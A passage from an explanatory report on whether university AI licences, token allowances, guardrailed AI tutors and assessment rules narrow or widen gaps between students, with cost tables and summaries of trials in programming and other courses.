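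The same allowance isn't equally useful to every student. It suits students who can work a little every day better than those who fit their coursework around shifts. It also gives a history student, who may never open Codex, as many credits as a computing student who needs it for an assignment. A university could instead pool the credits and give more to courses that require an agent, though a few heavy users could use them up.

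If students have to pay for extra credits themselves, those with more money can get more access to AI, which is the gap the university's licence was supposed to close. A 20% discount helps only students who can afford the discounted price.

### Token allowances in China

Some Chinese universities ration AI too, but much more generously. The University of Science and Technology of China gives every student and staff member 100 million tokens a day, with unused tokens expiring daily, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential*. Users can choose from Chinese models including DeepSeek-V4, GLM5.2 and the Qwen series. Tongji University in Shanghai began offering 100 million tokens a week in autumn 2026.

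The daily allowance would cover about 48 sessions like the one priced earlier at $4.50, in which a coding agent reads two million tokens and writes 50,000. At Tongji, a student could run about seven such sessions a day. Few students are likely to reach either limit unless they leave agents running unattended.

Universities can afford these allowances partly because the models are cheap. Yicai Global values 100 million tokens at several dozen yuan, or at least $3. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 100 million input tokens would cost $200 at the list price of $2 per million. Token counts are a poor way to compare universities unless the models are equally good, because a weaker model may need several attempts at a task that a stronger one completes in one.

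Actual use affects the cost even more. At Yicai Global's minimum price, a year of use by 10,000 people would be worth about $11 million if they all used the full daily allowance, and about $110,000 if they used 1% of it on average. A university can promise a very high limit as long as most people stay far below it.

In September 2026, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications opened free accounts for nearly 10,000 new students, each with a virtual server that has AI models installed. Students with weak laptops can run their work on the server, though they still need a good internet connection.

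### The case for buying

University leaders mostly argue that everyone should have the same tools. California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* says access was uneven across campuses before the contract and presents the licence as a way to prevent a "two-tiered system". The University of California president's office made the same argument in the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). So did University of Colorado president Todd Saliman in Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026). Some faculty agree. Nik Janos and Zach Justus, professors at CSU's Chico campus, wrote that without the subscription some students would have to rely on the more limited free version.

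By the standards of the first section, this argument supports giving students the same tools, but not yet the same chance to learn. Still, a bulk licence provides those tools cheaply. A student who buys Plus pays $240 a year, about 12 times Colorado's price per person.

The second argument is data protection. Stevens (2026) notes in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* that more than 28,000 people at Boulder already had ChatGPT accounts under their university email addresses, often without the protections the university wanted. Under the contract, OpenAI may not train its models on their conversations. CSU's contract has a similar clause, according to The Orion, the Chico student newspaper.

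The protection has limits. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*, the news organisation CalMatters tested CSU's version and found that conversations were kept out of training by default, but users could choose to share them. This seems to conflict with a clause that rules out training altogether. At Boulder, staff can't normally read students' chats, but the university collects each user's name, department, number of messages and credits used, and can request conversations for legal or compliance reasons. Students who fear being accused of cheating may therefore prefer a private account.

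### The case against

Critics at CSU object most to the cost. The system faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed the contract, and Tech Policy Press reported that departments were closing and several campuses had proposed layoffs. In an EdSource article that Local News Matters republished, Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, said the technology "is not right for the CSU at this budget moment". LAist reported that the California Faculty Association, which represents 29,000 CSU employees, also feared for its members' jobs.

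The contract's $13 million a year is about 9% of the $144 million, so cancelling it would not have prevented most of the cuts. Still, if a tutor costs $100,000 a year, that money would pay for 130 tutors, or about six per campus. Whether tutors or AI access would do more for struggling programming students is an open question, and the answer could depend on how long students in a course have to wait for help.

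All three public systems have faced complaints about a lack of consultation. UC's Academic Council, the executive body of its faculty senate, learned of the planned contract on October 21, 2026, and asked for a delay on October 30. The senate's chair, Susannah Scott, wrote to UC's president that the senate heard of the final decision one hour before the public announcement. Scott said that faculty disagreed about the contract but were united in their concern about how UC had made the decision. At Colorado, Stevens acknowledged that the university had not broadly consulted faculty, staff and students.

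Katie Karroum, a vice president of CSU's student association, said nobody consulted the association or even warned it about the first contract, and professors said they were "blindsided", according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). CSU disputes this, saying that a committee including students and faculty had advised it since 2024, and that this committee and its three subcommittees unanimously recommended the renewal. Both accounts can be true, because CSU could have heard from a few students and faculty on a committee without consulting the organisations that represent the rest.

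A university that provides a tool may seem to recommend it. UC faculty warned that the contract could signal "endorsement" of AI in all courses, according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026). Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, made a similar point about safety, citing ChatGPT's suspected danger to some users. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician at Cal Poly Maritime Academy, thinks such risks are a reason for universities to be involved. All three public systems stress that teachers still decide whether students may use AI in their courses.

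A student in a programming course may have a university account for Codex and a teacher who forbids using it, with no mention of the ban in the syllabus. CSU's student association wrote that some professors encourage AI while others penalise any perceived use, which creates "confusion, fear, and mistrust". If women react more strongly than men to a ban, as they did in the Norwegian experiment, unclear rules could also make women less likely to use a licence their university has paid for.

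The last objection is dependence on one supplier. When CSU renewed, its second priority, after data privacy, was continuity, so that users wouldn't have to start again with a new service. This is a sensible reason to stay, but it will apply equally at the next renewal, when it could weaken CSU's bargaining position. Colorado users can't transfer their full chat history when they leave, although they can copy important conversations by hand.

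So far, prices have fallen at CSU and at UC Davis, where the annual fee dropped from $240 to $144. But CSU's next-best offer was $8 per user per month, compared with OpenAI's $1.60. If OpenAI raised its price to that level, CSU's bill for 675,000 users would rise from $13 million to about $65 million a year. Annual exit options offer some protection, as do UC's and CSU's plans to use several suppliers. The supplier may also have problems unrelated to price. Three days before UC's announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by failing to secure its AI models.

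### Whether a licence narrows a gap

CSU claims in its FAQ that free access is "eliminating disparities" between campuses and student populations. This is true in the narrow sense that everyone can now have an account. CSU does not compare use or learning between groups there, and the survey figures it cites are for students, faculty and staff as a whole. In CSU's 2025 survey, 95% of student respondents had used an AI tool and 84% had used ChatGPT, but many could have used the free plan.

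Students also may not use the tools they are offered, as the little-known Copilot licence at Middlebury and the offer of GPT-4 in Code in Place showed. By April 2026, only 0.7% of CSU students had completed the voluntary AI training. Some students refuse to use AI on principle, and a licence doesn't help them. One of them, Yagmur Wernimont, a student at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, thinks AI is "making us dumber", and watched a classmate use ChatGPT to get full marks on an assignment while she fell behind.

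A university licence saves money for students who already pay for AI and gives the others a better tool than they had. In the Harvard survey, 40% of AI users without financial aid and 20% of those with aid paid for AI. Suppose the same shares pay for Plus in a group of 500 students without aid and a group of 500 with it. If a licence replaces Plus for nine months, the students without aid save $36,000 in total and those with aid save $18,000. But 400 students with aid get a better tool, compared with 300 without.

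Researchers could use CSU's history to test whether university-wide AI access affects learning. Before the systemwide contract, some campuses already provided AI tools and others did not. A difference-in-differences study could compare how the gap in supervised programming exam scores between low-income and other students changed at each group of campuses. Campuses that bought early probably differ in other ways, so researchers would need several years of results from before those purchases to check whether the gaps had been moving in parallel.

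Colorado could answer the simpler question of who uses its licence. The Boulder campus already records each user's messages and credits, though only for a rolling 90 days. It could link these records to student data and publish only group totals, which would show whether first-generation students use the tool as much as others without revealing anyone's conversations.

### Alternatives to a licence for everyone

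A university could instead pay only for students who can't afford a subscription, or only for courses that need one. The table compares the costs at an invented university with 20,000 students, of whom 6,000 have low incomes and 200 take a project course that requires a coding agent. A Plus subscription costs $20 a month.

| Option | Students with access | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu for everyone at $20 a year | 20,000 | $400,000 |
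| Plus for low-income students, nine months | 6,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Plus for the project course, four months | 200 | $16,000 |

Need-based subsidies cost more than twice as much as a licence here, because the university pays the retail price. They become cheaper only if few students apply, in which case many of the students they are meant for go without help. They also leave out students just above the income limit. Subsidies make more sense as a supplement to a licence, for example to buy agent credits for low-income students who run out.

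Few options suit computing better than course accounts. For $80 each, every student on the project course gets the same agent while the assignment requires it, and the teacher knows what everyone has. However, somebody has to manage the accounts, access ends with the course, and Plus limits may still be too low for daily agent work.

Universities can also run open AI models on their own machines. According to Whalen's *Why are California universities building data centers?* (2026), this can be cheaper than buying Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that UC and California's community colleges are discussing whether to expand such systems to save money and avoid data security risks. Both continue to work with commercial suppliers.

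Whether self-hosting saves money depends on what it replaces. Suppose machines and staff cost $300,000 a year. The system would save money above 15,000 people if it replaced a licence at $20 per person, but only above 150,000 if it replaced one at UC's $2. Self-hosting compares more favourably for coding agents. If 500 computing students each run 60 agent sessions a year at $4.50 per session, the commercial bill is $135,000, and it grows with every session. An extra session on the university's own machines costs little until they are full. They will probably be full the night before a deadline, and access would then be rationed by a queue.

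### Colleges that can afford none of this

Most colleges can't run an AI system alone. Frank Würthwein, director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, says only 14 of California's more than 400 degree-granting institutions are large research universities that might have the staff for it. He says the rest must pay for expensive commercial services, "go without or find a different model" (Bruch, 2026, *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*).

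His centre offers one through CENIC AIR, a shared computing network. Colleges must find the money to buy their own machines and house them, while the centre and its partner CENIC, which connects California's schools and colleges to the internet, handle operations, security and support. In March 2026 the network had 1,044 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at more than 20 campuses. That is about one for every 2,600 students at the community colleges and CSU, so the network couldn't give them all an agent at once, but it could serve scheduled classes.

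Small colleges also have little power to negotiate a licence. A college with 2,000 students and staff would pay $288,000 a year at UC Davis's price for individual licences, but about $39,000 at CSU's price. Colleges could get closer to the lower figure by buying together.

Colleges can also use free tools from technology companies. An official at California's community colleges expected these to save "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to News From The States, but could not give an exact figure. Colleges that depend on free tools risk sudden changes like those to GitHub's student plan.

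When students transfer, unequal access between colleges can become unequal experience within a class. Half of CSU's new students and 30% of UC's come from community colleges. Some could reach a third-year project course without having used a coding agent, while their classmates have had one since their first semester. At CSU's price, access for all 2.2 million community college students would cost about $42 million a year. The colleges have asked the state for $10 million once and $30 million a year for AI training and literacy, according to California Community Colleges. Even if they spent all of that on licences instead, the $40 million available in the first year would not quite cover the cost.

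## What can teachers do to keep gaps from widening?

Teachers decide what to teach about AI, which tool to recommend, who gets help from a person and what counts towards the mark. Each of these decisions can narrow one gap while leaving another open. Most teachers have no say in which AI services their university buys, and they can't stop some students from paying for better ones.

### Teaching students to use AI

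Lessons on AI are meant to change habits such as asking AI for an answer before trying the problem. The aim is to close the gap in how students use AI, and through that the gap in how much they benefit from it.

Purdue University has tried such a lesson, the AI-Lab, with hundreds of students. Dickey, Bejarano and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI-Lab Intervention*, describe four stages:

1. The instructor picks an AI tool and a course topic on which it makes mistakes.
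2. Students read about AI and prompting before class.
3. In class, the instructor demonstrates the tool on the topic. Students then try harder questions, compare the mistakes they find and correct them.
4. For homework, students must either guide the AI to a correct solution or document its failure.

Dickey and colleagues surveyed students before and after the lab in 2024 and analysed 831 pairs of responses, mostly from second-year computing courses. The share of computing students who felt comfortable using AI for debugging rose from 50.5% to 57.5%, while the share who used it for homework at least moderately often stayed at about a third. In focus groups, students said they had learned to give the AI more context and to doubt its answers.

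The paper calls these changes large, with rank-biserial correlations of 0.88 to 0.94, but these figures seem to be miscalculated. They match a formula that wrongly includes students who gave the same answer both times, so it produces a high number when hardly anyone changes. The same formula gives 0.89 for openness to using AI for debugging, which did not change significantly (p = 0.66). The published p-values suggest correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which are small on the paper's own scale.

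Dickey and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or ethnicity. But they had no control group and did not test learning, so their study can't show whether the lab narrows the gap in how much students benefit from AI. The lab could widen that gap if weaker students, now more comfortable with AI, ask it for more answers. To find out, researchers would have to assign the lab at random and compare how it affects weaker and stronger students' scores on a test taken without AI.

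The lab also needs an AI tool that makes mistakes, and such tools are becoming hard to find for introductory courses. In the trial by Yi and colleagues, GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on the Python assignment. Teachers could instead use code that works but does more than the task requires. They could also use the autocompletion quiz that Bernstein and colleagues mention, in which students practise telling good code suggestions from bad ones.

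AI lessons should probably be compulsory, whatever they contain. Lima do Nascimento (2026), a mathematics teacher, argues in *Every student needs a minimum AI requirement* that optional workshops attract the students who are already best served. This is an opinion, but very few students at California State University completed its voluntary training.

### How a guardrailed tutor works

A guardrailed tutor gives every student the same tool and makes copying harder, so it targets both the access gap and the benefit gap. Developers usually build one by adding a system prompt to an ordinary language model. The prompt contains instructions, hidden from the student, to explain and give hints but not write the solution. The software may also send the model the assignment, the student's current code and relevant course material.

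Suppose a student writes a program to check whether a list contains a repeated value. The inner loop starts at the same position as the outer one, so the program compares the first value with itself and reports a repeat in every list that isn't empty. An ordinary chatbot would probably correct the starting position, while an AI tutor with guardrails might ask which two values the program compares first.

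AI tools for programming students differ in how much of the solution they reveal. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes CodeAid, which explains solutions in pseudocode and marks the faulty parts of a student's code, and CodeHelp, which lets instructors change its settings and see what students ask. The tutor in *EduGuard* (2026) often asked students to trace a loop or predict an output, but only ten students took part in its pilot.

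### Whether guardrails protect learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test, which took place in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students, to practise with one of two GPT-4 tutors or with only their books and notes. One tutor, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, was told to give hints without the full answer, and its prompt contained the correct solution and common mistakes supplied by teachers. All the students then took an exam without help. The table uses figures from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

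| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 14 points higher | 5 points lower |
| GPT Tutor | 36 points higher | About the same |

The guardrails prevented the harm but did not raise exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for GPT Tutor's effect on those scores runs from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher. Both tools narrowed the spread of practice scores, but neither significantly changed the spread of exam scores. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have thought the gap between students was closing.

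Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct answers and withheld them from students. When asked for an answer, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think copying caused most of the harm, partly because exam scores did not fall significantly more on questions where GPT Base had made more logical errors during practice. Current models make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy does not discourage copying.

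*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can raise independent performance. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, in subjects such as statistics and data analytics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to use them immediately or wait a term. Scores on assessments taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Many of the tools were coaches or tutors, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

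The trial can't show which tools worked best, and Li and colleagues don't report separate results for weaker and stronger students. Use was uneven in some classes. One instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". If the students who used it once were those who most needed help, the average could have risen while the gap widened.

An earlier study by Tran and colleagues provides more direct evidence on the benefit gap. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports that slower, question-based tutoring in that study led to larger gains, particularly for students with less prior knowledge. Faster tutoring helped more advanced students at first, but they retained less.

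### When students go around the guardrails

Guardrails help only students who keep using the tool. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 students in an introductory C course an AI tutor with a "See Solution" button that turned off the guardrails. Half of the students pressed it for at least one of three exercises, and 14% pressed it for all three.

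Students who looked at the solutions to all three exercises averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for everyone else. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the highest quarter to look every time. These results don't prove that seeing solutions lowered anyone's marks, because students who found the exercises hard had more reason to look. Occasional use doesn't seem to be a warning sign, since students who looked once or twice scored as well as those who never looked.

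Some students pressed the button because they were stuck or short of time, and others pressed it to check their own answer. One wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy". The tutor didn't know what the exercise was unless students told it, which may have made its hints less useful. The stakes were very low (0.1% of the course mark), and the teachers had said students were free to use the button.

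Removing the button doesn't stop students from opening ChatGPT in another window. Eastwood and colleagues randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course to one of four AI tutors with guardrails and analysed results from 132 of the students. Two of the tutors only asked questions, and the other two gave short explanations. One tutor of each kind could see the exercise and the student's code.

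Students rated the tutor that saw everything but only asked questions lowest for helping them complete the exercises (3.53 out of 5, against 4.12 to 4.27 for the others). Perhaps students find it especially frustrating when a tutor can see the bug but doesn't point it out. Overall, 15% of students used another AI tool. Among those with the lowest-rated tutor, 23% did, but this difference was not significant. These figures may understate how many students leave their assigned tutor for another tool, because the analysis excluded those who never used the assigned one.

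Teachers can also make copying less useful. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an AI mathematics tutor with guardrails on more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so copying one answer wasn't enough. Under this rule, pupils with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than those without it on a question like the first ones they had practised, though the gain was only marginally significant. Programming teachers could ask a student who has seen a solution to solve a similar exercise without help.

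### Help from people

Teaching assistants can use AI on students' behalf, which removes the access gap because no student needs an account. In *Utilizing ChatGPT in a Data Structures and Algorithms Course* (Jamie, Hajihashemi and Alipour, 2024), researchers randomly divided 40 undergraduates into two groups. One group had ordinary teaching. In the other, the teaching assistant used ChatGPT to answer questions and write exercises, following a prompt that broke each problem into steps, and checked everything before showing it to students.

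The first group scored 16.5 points higher on average across exercises, quizzes and exams (p < 0.001). This is a very large effect. With 20 students in each group, a p-value that low normally requires a difference of at least 1.1 standard deviations, whereas Li and colleagues cite an average of 0.47 for active learning in university science and technology courses. The same assistant seems to have taught both groups and knew which one was supposed to do better. The study is a promising example of human checking, but it is poor evidence that such checking narrows gaps, because Jamie and colleagues don't compare weaker and stronger students.

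*Verified, not generated* looks at which students gained, though in first-year economics rather than computing. For one half of the course, the lecturer used AI to make podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides from the course material. A teaching assistant the students knew checked them all before release. The other half of the course had none of these materials, and neither half had them the year before. 85 students took the course each year.

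The most important result concerns marks below 30 out of 50, or 60%, a grade boundary that many British graduate employers use.

| Half of the course | Students below 30, year before | Students below 30, year with materials | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI materials in the second year | 20 | 9 | −12.9 points |
| Without AI materials | 6 | 16 | +11.8 points |

The difference between the two changes is 24.7 percentage points (p = 0.001), and it stayed at about 20 points when the researchers removed the eight weakest students from the earlier year's results. The average gain was only 2.34 marks and was much less robust. About three quarters of that gain came from the bottom fifth of students, so the materials appear to have helped the students who most needed help.

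But nearly half of the 24.7 points comes from worse results in the half without the materials. Students may have moved revision time from that half to the other, in which case the materials would have changed what they studied more than how much they learned. The study also can't separate the effect of checking the materials from the effect of having them, because nobody received unchecked ones.

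Checking took about 30 minutes a week, regardless of how many students used the materials. In a programming course, the assistant would also have to run each example and make sure it used only what the course had taught. Live answers may be quick to check too. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British schools, human tutors approved most AI-drafted messages unchanged. But checkers could start approving answers out of habit, and students would keep trusting a label that was no longer reliable.

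### Three rules for coursework

A teacher can forbid AI in coursework, permit one tool that everyone has, or allow any tool.

| Rule | What happens to the advantage of a paid plan | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Disappears if everyone complies | Students who break the rule gain marks over those who follow it |
| One permitted tool | Disappears for students who keep to that tool | Some secretly use a stronger one |
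| Any tool | Remains | Marks depend partly on what students can pay |

A ban works best under supervision. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, hardly anyone in the group barred from AI used it, because staff were watching. At home, a ban mostly restrains students who follow rules, and in the Norwegian experiment it reduced women's intended use more than men's. Teachers can't replace supervision with AI detectors, because detectors wrongly flag some honest students' work.

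Even an enforced ban could deprive some students of useful help. Students allowed to use AI in that experiment learned more, although programmers in Bergh and Vassar's study did worse with ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes also found that students without AI overestimated how much it would have raised their scores. Students who follow a ban may therefore feel more disadvantaged than they are.

Allowing only one AI tool is the fairest rule in theory, particularly if the university already has a licence for it. But teachers can't see which tools students use at home, so the rule is easiest to justify when other tools offer little advantage over the permitted one, or when few marks depend on unsupervised work.

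### How assessment changes the value of a paid plan

The advantage a paid AI plan gives a student in the final mark depends on how much each part of the course counts. Suppose a paid plan adds 2 points out of 100 to the student's homework mark and 10 to the project mark, but nothing to work done without AI.

| What counts towards the final mark | Advantage of the paid plan |
|---|---|
| 20% homework, 50% project, 30% supervised tests | 0.4 + 5.0 = 5.4 points |
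| 10% homework, 20% project, 70% supervised tests | 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 points |
| 10% homework, 10% project, 10% oral explanation of the project, 70% supervised tests | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 points |

The paid plan may also affect learning. If students who pay copy more and score 3 points lower in supervised tests, they would still finish 4.5 points ahead in the first course, but 0.9 points behind in the third. In the first course, they would get higher grades for using a tool that harmed their learning.

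Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in Chinese schools for 30 months and estimated that taking up AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered closed-book exam scores by 20% within six months. Pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes in their lives could explain part of this.

Supervised tests can make other gaps more visible. In the San Diego course built around Copilot, the gap by ethnicity was 8.4 points on exams and 2.5 points on projects. Given these gaps, moving 30% of the final mark from projects to exams would widen the gap in final marks by about 1.8 points. Teachers shouldn't rely on project marks to hide the gap, but if they add exams, they should also give students more practice for them. Several short tests are better than a single test because the mark then doesn't depend on one day.

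In an oral check, a student explains part of their program, predicts what would happen if a line changed, or makes a small change. This rewards the understanding that Balepur and colleagues found missing among agent users in their trial. Checking 300 students for ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Nervous students and those working in a second language may do worse than their understanding deserves. Teachers can help by using fixed questions and a marking guide, and by letting students answer in writing under supervision.

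Teachers can also limit how much a stronger tool can raise a student's mark on a project. If a program of a few hundred lines can get full marks and extra features earn no extra marks, a student with a paid coding agent gains less of an advantage. Marking early plans and drafts gives students a reason to start sooner, but AI can write those too.

### A plan for one introductory programming course

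Suppose an introductory programming course has 300 students and lasts 12 weeks. The university has no licence for an AI tool. About 45 students pay for one, and the rest use free plans. A third of the class are first-generation students.

Teachers can provide an AI tutor with guardrails that can see the exercise and the student's code. It gives short explanations as well as questions, and shows a worked solution after three serious attempts. The student then has to solve a similar exercise without help. The tutor in the study by Kapoor and colleagues cost $53 in model fees for one lab, or about 6 cents per student. At that rate, 12 weekly labs would cost $216 for a class of 300. Even ten times that amount would be far less than the $24,000 it would cost to buy every student ChatGPT Plus for four months.

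In week 1, students take a short supervised pretest and report their programming experience. In week 2, a compulsory class teaches them to try first, ask for an explanation and test the answer. They compare two AI-written programs, one of which fails on an empty list, and then write a third without AI. The teacher repeats the exercise in week 6 with harder code.

The course uses the third marking scheme in the table above. Students may use any AI tool for homework and the project, because only honest students would follow a ban on paid plans. A one-sentence rule in the syllabus prohibits AI in the supervised tests. The project is small enough to complete with a free plan.

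After the first supervised test in week 4, the teacher invites the 60 lowest-scoring students to weekly tutorials in groups of six. Selecting by score avoids singling anyone out by background. The tutorials take 80 hours of staff time over eight weeks. Oral checks take another 50 hours and checking AI study materials takes 6, for a total of 136 hours, so staff time costs much more than the AI.

The teacher then compares groups at each step, using totals that don't identify anyone.

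| Question | What to compare between groups | What to do about a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Can students use the tools? | Working accounts and suitable laptops in week 1 | Lend laptops and open the lab in the evening |
| Do they use them? | Use of the tutor by week 4 | Use it in class and ask non-users why they stay away |
| Do they learn? | Supervised scores, adjusted for the pretest | Add tutorials and practice without AI |
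| Do they stay? | Withdrawals and missed tests | Contact students after the first missed test |

One year of results isn't enough to tell whether the plan works. With 100 first-generation students and 200 others, the margin of error on the gap in exam scores is about ±0.24 standard deviations. The gap would have to change by about half a standard deviation from one year to the next for the teacher to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, so the teacher should combine several years of results before judging the plan. The teacher can still deal with a missing laptop or an unused account in the first week.
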